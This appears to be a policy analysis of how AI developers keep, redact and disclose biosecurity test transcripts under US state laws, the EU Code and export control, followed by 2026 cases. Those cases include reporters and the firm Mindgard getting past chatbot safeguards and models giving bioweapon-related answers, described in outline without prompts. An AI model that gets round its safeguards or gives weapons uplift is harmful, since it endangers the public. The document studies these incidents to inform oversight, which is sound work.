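Under California law, a developer may not stop employees who assess biosecurity risks, even through a confidentiality agreement, from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a danger they have reasonable cause to believe is specific and substantial. This protection is for employees, so a virologist who tests the model as an outside contractor may not have it.

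Whether a model's answer is new also matters legally under SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A plan that assembles scattered facts for the first time probably isn't substantially similar to any one source, but the text leaves this open. If a grader searched the literature and found no match, the record of that search might become evidence that the answer was new.

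If someone copied such a plan from the company's archive, the company would not necessarily have to report the theft to the state. The list of incidents that developers must report includes theft of a model's weights if it leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has already happened, but not theft of test records.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to document and retain detailed test results, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also described an annual independent audit and a right for two state bodies to see unredacted safety protocols.

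*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment to the Act on March 27, 2026. The amendment brought the Act close to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk lists the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain redactions and five-year retention period as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework and report requirements identical. If they are identical, New York has dropped the state provision that would most clearly have covered the results of biology tests.

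The Department of Financial Services receives summaries of internal-use assessments every three months, as state officials do in California. The policy-tracking site PolicyRisk describes these summaries as confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

### Auditors in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies most of California's rules on redaction and adds an annual audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to check whether they met their duties on frameworks, reports and redactions. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

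The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. This may include trajectories, depending on the audit. An auditor checking whether a system card accurately summarises a biology test has a good reason to read some of them. But the audit is about compliance, and a developer could argue that the scores and written procedures are enough. SB 315 doesn't name anyone to settle such a disagreement.

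Developers can require auditors to read material on the company's premises and keep it confidential, and can restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These conditions resemble the document review rooms that Charnock and colleagues describe. They could make it harder for an auditor to document a company's mistakes. The audit report must describe the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so readers may at least learn whether the auditor looked at the transcripts.

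The company publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends that copy to the state. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed", plus five years. "A frontier model" could mean the model in the audit, but DLA Piper (2026) describes the period as lasting as long as developers deploy a frontier model. If any frontier model counts, the five years won't start until the company withdraws its last one.

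Illinois does not normally receive unredacted reports, but any that reach the state are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, as are the auditor's notes and work papers.

A federal system may eventually replace this one. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

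### Dates and penalties

EU developers' duties began in August 2025, but regulators had to wait one year to enforce them for new models and two years for existing ones, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The Code contains no fines, so the figure below comes from the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. The Illinois amounts are from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

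| Rules | When they apply | Minimum retention | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones | Ten years for descriptions of tests, five for incident records | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Five years for redacted information | $1 million per violation |
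| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Five years for redacted information | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Five years for redacted information; audit reports for the period of deployment plus five years | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties in California. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face one in California.

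California may not be able to fine a company for destroying a record too early. SB 53 lists the violations that lead to a penalty, such as failing to publish a compliant document or report an incident, but the list doesn't include failing to keep unredacted information. The attorney general could still argue that a redacted report is not "compliant" unless the developer keeps the original.

These laws also leave out many holders of test records. The duties in all three states fall on companies that train very large general models, not on the evaluators who test them, so the laws would not require SecureBio to keep its transcripts. They also would not cover a small company with a specialised program for designing molecules, such as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in 2021.

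### Export control and foreign readers

Export-control law can limit who reads test records, though it doesn't set a retention period for them. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), even if both people work in the same US office. US permanent residents are exempt, but for other foreign nationals the company may need a government licence before letting them open the file.

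The regulations cover certain information needed to develop or produce listed items, which include many dangerous pathogens and toxins. They generally don't cover published information. In the invented trajectory, they would therefore not cover the nine steps that restate published work, but they might cover the unpublished change. It is unclear how they treat an AI model's idea that nobody has tested and that may not work.

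A scientist may be free to publish a finding but need an export licence to share it privately with a foreign colleague, as with the H5N1 papers. Export control is therefore a weak reason to redact a system card, even though all three states allow redactions to comply with federal law. It is a much bigger obstacle to managed access, which depends on sharing unpublished material with selected people.

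AI companies employ many foreign nationals, so a developer that chose its reviewers only for their expertise could break the law without sending a file anywhere. The same could happen if an Illinois auditor brought a foreign specialist to the company's reading room. A developer should check for this before it names the readers, although RAND's procedure doesn't mention it until later.

Sending a trajectory from California to the AI Office in Brussels is an export in the ordinary sense. The company could argue that export controls are among the national security laws that permit redactions under the EU Code. That argument would be weaker if the company could have obtained a licence but never applied.

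### One record under all the rules

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU Code. In February 2028 it runs the test that produces the invented trajectory, and in March it releases the model in Europe and the United States. Its system card shows the twelve-step plan with all the hazardous details blacked out, including the entire changed step.

The AI Office should receive the plan in full, with the model's reasoning and its eleven searches, because an unpublished method involving a controlled pathogen materially affects the risk assessment. The grader's correction might stay with the company. The developer must keep its description of the test until at least March 2038.

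In the published card, the developer gives public safety as its reason for the redactions. California, New York and Illinois then require it to keep the blacked-out text for five years, until March 2033 if the period starts on publication.

That summer an auditor reads the trajectory on the company's premises to comply with the Illinois law. The auditor quotes the changed step in the unredacted audit report to explain why the redaction was justified, although citing a file number would have been enough. If the company withdraws the model in March 2030, it must keep that report until March 2035, or longer if it still offers another frontier model. The quotation therefore creates a second copy of the most dangerous passage, with a later deletion date than the redacted text.

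In June 2029, new research convinces the company's biologists that the changed step would work and that no treatment could counter it, so they want to delete the record. The state laws prevent the company from deleting the plan because it published a redacted version, but they don't clearly protect the model's reasoning or the grader's notes, which never appeared in the card. The company could therefore have to keep the instructions but be free to delete the evidence of how the model arrived at them and what the expert thought.

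If the system card had given only a score, the state redaction rules would not have required the company to keep any of the trajectory. The EU Code would still be an obstacle to deleting it, because the AI Office could ask for more samples from the test. The AI Office would also have its own copy, which the company couldn't delete.

The company can still reduce the risk a good deal, because the state laws require it to keep the information but don't specify where or in how many copies. It could keep one encrypted copy offline, give the key to two named people and delete the copies in backups, graders' folders and shared drives. It could also ask the auditor to issue a corrected report that replaces the quotation with a file number, though the company might still have to keep the original. When the last retention period ends, it can destroy the key.

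## Test transcripts given to journalists in 2026

The laws on test records mostly bind developers, but developers are rarely the only ones who have seen a dangerous answer. In 2026, biosecurity experts gave reporters more than a dozen chatbot conversations. The New York Times based its April article, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, on them.

### Who shared what

The Times describes its sources as part of a small group of experts whom AI companies enlist to look for catastrophic risks. But most of the conversations in the article seem to come from publicly available products, and only one clearly comes from a paid test.

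One transcript records a test by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot told him how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment. It then planned an attack, answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk.

His confidentiality agreement stopped him from naming the chatbot. He also asked the paper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics because he feared they might inspire an attack. The article doesn't make clear whether he handed over the transcript or only described it.

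Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared transcripts of his chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude about ways of dispersing biological material, diseases of livestock and a new toxin. He withheld other chats he thought too dangerous to share. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Times describes these chats as his own probing of the companies' products.

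A third scientist, from the Midwest, asked the paper not to name him because he feared professional reprisals. He had asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He said the answer contained errors, but thought it could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

### The companies' replies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the chats didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini chats and found only public, harmless information. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious questions, including the one about the virus. A refusal now doesn't prove that the earlier answer was dangerous, because companies also block harmless questions as a precaution. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said her company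 does this deliberately in biology.

Sanderford also gave the fullest defence. Claude had given Esvelt a recipe for a toxin to use on animal pests, and he believed a biologist could fairly easily adapt it for use on people. Sanderford disagreed, saying there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and "giving someone what they'd need to act".

Her distinction is sound, and critics of the MegaSyn list made much the same point about its untested molecules. But what someone would need depends on their experience. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a fine Swiss watch that no amateur could take apart and put back together, but he was still concerned about what experienced people might do with AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told the Times that such people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one, so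 help with logistics could be useful to them. A chat might therefore help a professional even if it was useless to a beginner. None of the companies gave the Times test results showing that these chats wouldn't help either group.

### Redactions and checks

The scientists made some of the cuts, and the newspaper made the rest. The article does not mention any government agency or biosecurity body advising on what to leave out.

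The Times omitted Relman's pathogen but printed the means of dispersal from one of Esvelt's ChatGPT conversations. Kuhn had singled out that conversation as one that could help skilled biologists refine a plan. In Bostrom's terms, the Times published the idea but withheld the data. An MIT web page for Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, the same article under its original headline, repeats the idea, as does *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI denied that the conversation would meaningfully help anyone, and if OpenAI is right, the repetition did little harm. But the Times could have made its point about the chatbot's behaviour just as well without naming the means of dispersal.

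To check the claims, the newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". This is more expert review than many system cards offer for a single answer. But the article doesn't report how many of the seven agreed, which answers contained errors or whether anyone searched the literature to see what was new.

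Reporters also ran their own tests. Using a standard way around the safeguards, they got ChatGPT to discuss a lethal virus. Esvelt said Anthropic had changed Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss one threat to agriculture, but the reporters still got details about it from a Claude model. Sanderford said the design that allowed this was intentional and carried less risk. The tests showed that the problem went beyond a few old transcripts, but they also left a newspaper holding hazardous records that it had created.

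Without the details, readers could judge whether a company's product had answered a question it should have refused, because they needed to know only the general subject and that the product had answered. They had to rely on the experts to judge whether an answer was correct or new.

The article also omits the number of attempts each example took and the number of refusals, though publishing them would have given an attacker very little information. These numbers matter because people who were already worried about chatbots chose the examples, and a model that gives a dangerous answer once in three tries is a different problem from one that gives it once in 3,000. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit makes independent confirmation of the transcripts more valuable, though it is no reason to doubt them.

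### When a tester thinks the fix is inadequate

After Relman's test, the company added some safeguards, but he thought they were insufficient. The company decides whether a fix is good enough, and a contractor who disagrees may have no one else to appeal to. California's whistleblower protection covers employees and may not cover a contractor like him.

Testers used to be able to take their warnings to the government, which was a better route than going to journalists. In spring 2023, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small box of test tubes into the White House to brief officials. The tubes held the unassembled ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. Esvelt had helped prepare the demonstration by asking ChatGPT which materials to buy. At the briefing, officials could ask for details that would be unsafe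 to publish.

By 2026, testers had fewer experts in the US government to brief. The New York Times reported that several senior biosecurity experts, including the leading scientist on the National Security Council, had left the executive branch in 2025 and had not been replaced. A White House official replied that staff at the council and several agencies were still working on biodefence. A tester can reasonably doubt that a private warning would have any effect, and Esvelt and other scientists hope public scrutiny will push companies to act.

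Publicity is easiest to justify for a product already on sale. Anyone can ask it the same question, so secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation. The argument is weaker for a model tested before release, since the public may never get the version that gave the dangerous answer.

The scientists who spoke to the Times worried that articles about these risks could give attackers a road map. Even with every technical detail removed, an article could still draw attackers' attention to the risks. Giving transcripts to a newspaper also increases the number of people who see them. Reporters, editors and seven outside experts may all have handled some of the material, and the Times didn't explain in its article how it stores the material or when it will delete it.

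The tester may also be wrong. Someone who sees only the model's answers may not know that the company monitors accounts or plans another filter. Even a distinguished scientist can overestimate a danger, as Stephen Arnon did with his botulinum toxin. Companies that fear exposure might hire fewer outspoken experts or write stricter contracts, which would leave more problems undiscovered.

Relman's compromise avoided much of this harm but removed most of the pressure on the company. Readers couldn't demand better safeguards from a company they couldn't identify, and competitors couldn't check whether their own models gave similar answers. Esvelt, by contrast, named the products, and all three companies had to respond.

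A tester could instead give the full transcript to an independent body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and tell a reporter only that the fix seems inadequate. The institute could repeat the test and announce whether the problem remained, without publishing the model's answer. The tester's contract would have to allow this, and the company would have to let the institute test the model. If the institute or the company refused, the tester could still go to the press.

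### Three other disclosures

Three more disclosures in 2026 involved different kinds of records. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported on dangerous questions people had asked ChatGPT. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises that investigation. In September, the BBC reported that the security-testing company Mindgard had got past the safeguards of Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* covers those findings. The same month, Anthropic reported on its own users' activity in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

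| Disclosure | Whose records | Who knew before the public | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, July | Conversations of ChatGPT users | OpenAI, which did not tell the police; later, outside experts | The instructions themselves, in other outlets' accounts of the story |
| Mindgard, September | Mindgard's own tests of Kimi | Moonshot, by the time it answered the BBC; whether it heard from Mindgard first is unclear | The answers and the bypass, in Mint's account |
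| Anthropic, September | Conversations of Claude users | Government authorities and other AI companies, in the first case | Countries, institutions, and most agents and techniques |

### The Journal and ChatGPT's users

The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other big AI companies. According to Pearl, hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and OpenAI said that most of the questions concerned poisons. He thinks the chats were real use rather than an exercise. But possibly nobody knows what the users wanted, and Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account, notes that some may only have been testing the chatbot's limits.

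Herald Business, a South Korean outlet, reports that biology and terrorism experts read the conversations and found some answers lethally accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* attributes the remark about high-school students to employees. The remark deserves more weight if it came from outside experts, who are more independent than employees already in dispute with management.

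OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Staff kept finding troubling answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn, according to The Decoder. Executives also reportedly told employees that the models shouldn't refuse too often, since refusals could hinder health researchers. Like Relman, some insiders saw the company's response and thought it fell short. OpenAI told the Journal that its safeguards had become "significantly stronger".

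OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report them to the authorities, and US law didn't require it to. The company tells the authorities only when it sees an immediate and credible risk to others, according to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*, a Greek report on the Journal's story. In one conversation that seems to come close to that standard, a user who had received detailed instructions for a toxin then reportedly mentioned intending to kill his parents, according to Realitatea.

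Members of Congress from both parties have proposed making such reports compulsory, according to Newsit. A low threshold for reporting would send the police the private chats of many novelists, students and curious people, but a stated intention to kill named relatives is a much clearer signal than a question about chemistry. The Journal's story also raises a privacy problem, because the ChatGPT users presumably never agreed to let outside experts read their chats, whereas Relman and Esvelt chose to discuss their own.

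### Mindgard and Moonshot

Mindgard found the weakness in July while testing two Kimi models. After bypassing the safeguards, its researchers could get the models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, and the models offered further ideas. The researchers didn't establish whether any of the information would work. The finding is good evidence that Kimi's refusals were weak, but it doesn't show that the models could provide dangerous information. Mindgard sells security testing, so even an accurate story about another company's broken safeguards helps its business.

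This disclosure was the closest of the four that year to ordinary security research. An outside company tested Moonshot's product, and by September the two companies were discussing the results. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and welcomed third-party testing.

Testers usually publish the details after a weakness is fixed, but that is riskier here because Kimi is an open-weight model, and a fix doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. Mindgard could safely publish the kind of weakness and how often its attempts succeeded, but it has no obvious date for releasing the prompts.

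### Anthropic's report on its users

Anthropic described five cases. Three involved viruses: work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, plans for adapting bird flu to mammals, and a grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The other two involved toxins and venoms, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the work, but the people in the first case regained access within days.

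The company doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm or that the cases are evidence of an imminent threat. In the bird flu case, it judged that Claude had given limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning. Safety filters had confined that researcher to the company's weakest models. The filters let most of the toxin work through by design, because they target known weapons and the methods used in that work can also produce medicines.

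Anthropic finished its first investigation in May and shared the findings with the authorities and the affected AI companies that month, about four months before the public heard about them. This gave officials time to act while the details were still private. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, also reviewed the report before its release and called its examples chilling. Reading a draft report is a much weaker check than reading the conversations themselves, which the seven experts did in April.

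Anthropic says it withheld the names of countries, institutions, biological agents and techniques, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger. But it names the virus in the first case and gives enough detail about the second and third to identify the type of virus. The company may have decided these details were too well known to be worth hiding. If so, its general statement about redaction is wrong, and readers can't rely on it to work out what is missing.

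The redactions also removed the information an outsider would need to check the most serious suggestion, that some of the work might support a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that without knowing a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and the source of funding, nobody can determine what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. Military institutes also study infectious diseases to protect their own troops. Another expert, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the cases were consistent with ordinary scientists getting around regional blocks to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

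Secrecy is an ambiguous sign. In the fifth case, Anthropic found it notable that the researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. But Anthropic also kept them vague in its own report, for reasons it considered responsible, and the researcher might have had similar reasons.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gounder points out that the company didn't say how many were worrying. Disclosing that number would have helped readers judge how unusual the five published cases were without identifying anyone.

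The company has an interest in how people read these cases. It concludes that providers can safely offer advanced biological help only through programmes for trusted users, and that they must keep some data to identify misuse. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins still credited it with catching the attempts and publishing them voluntarily. Its argument for retention is reasonable, since a company can't investigate conversations it hasn't kept. But a larger archive of users' chats would also contain more dangerous answers, and the Journal's story shows that such chats can reach outside readers without the users' consent.
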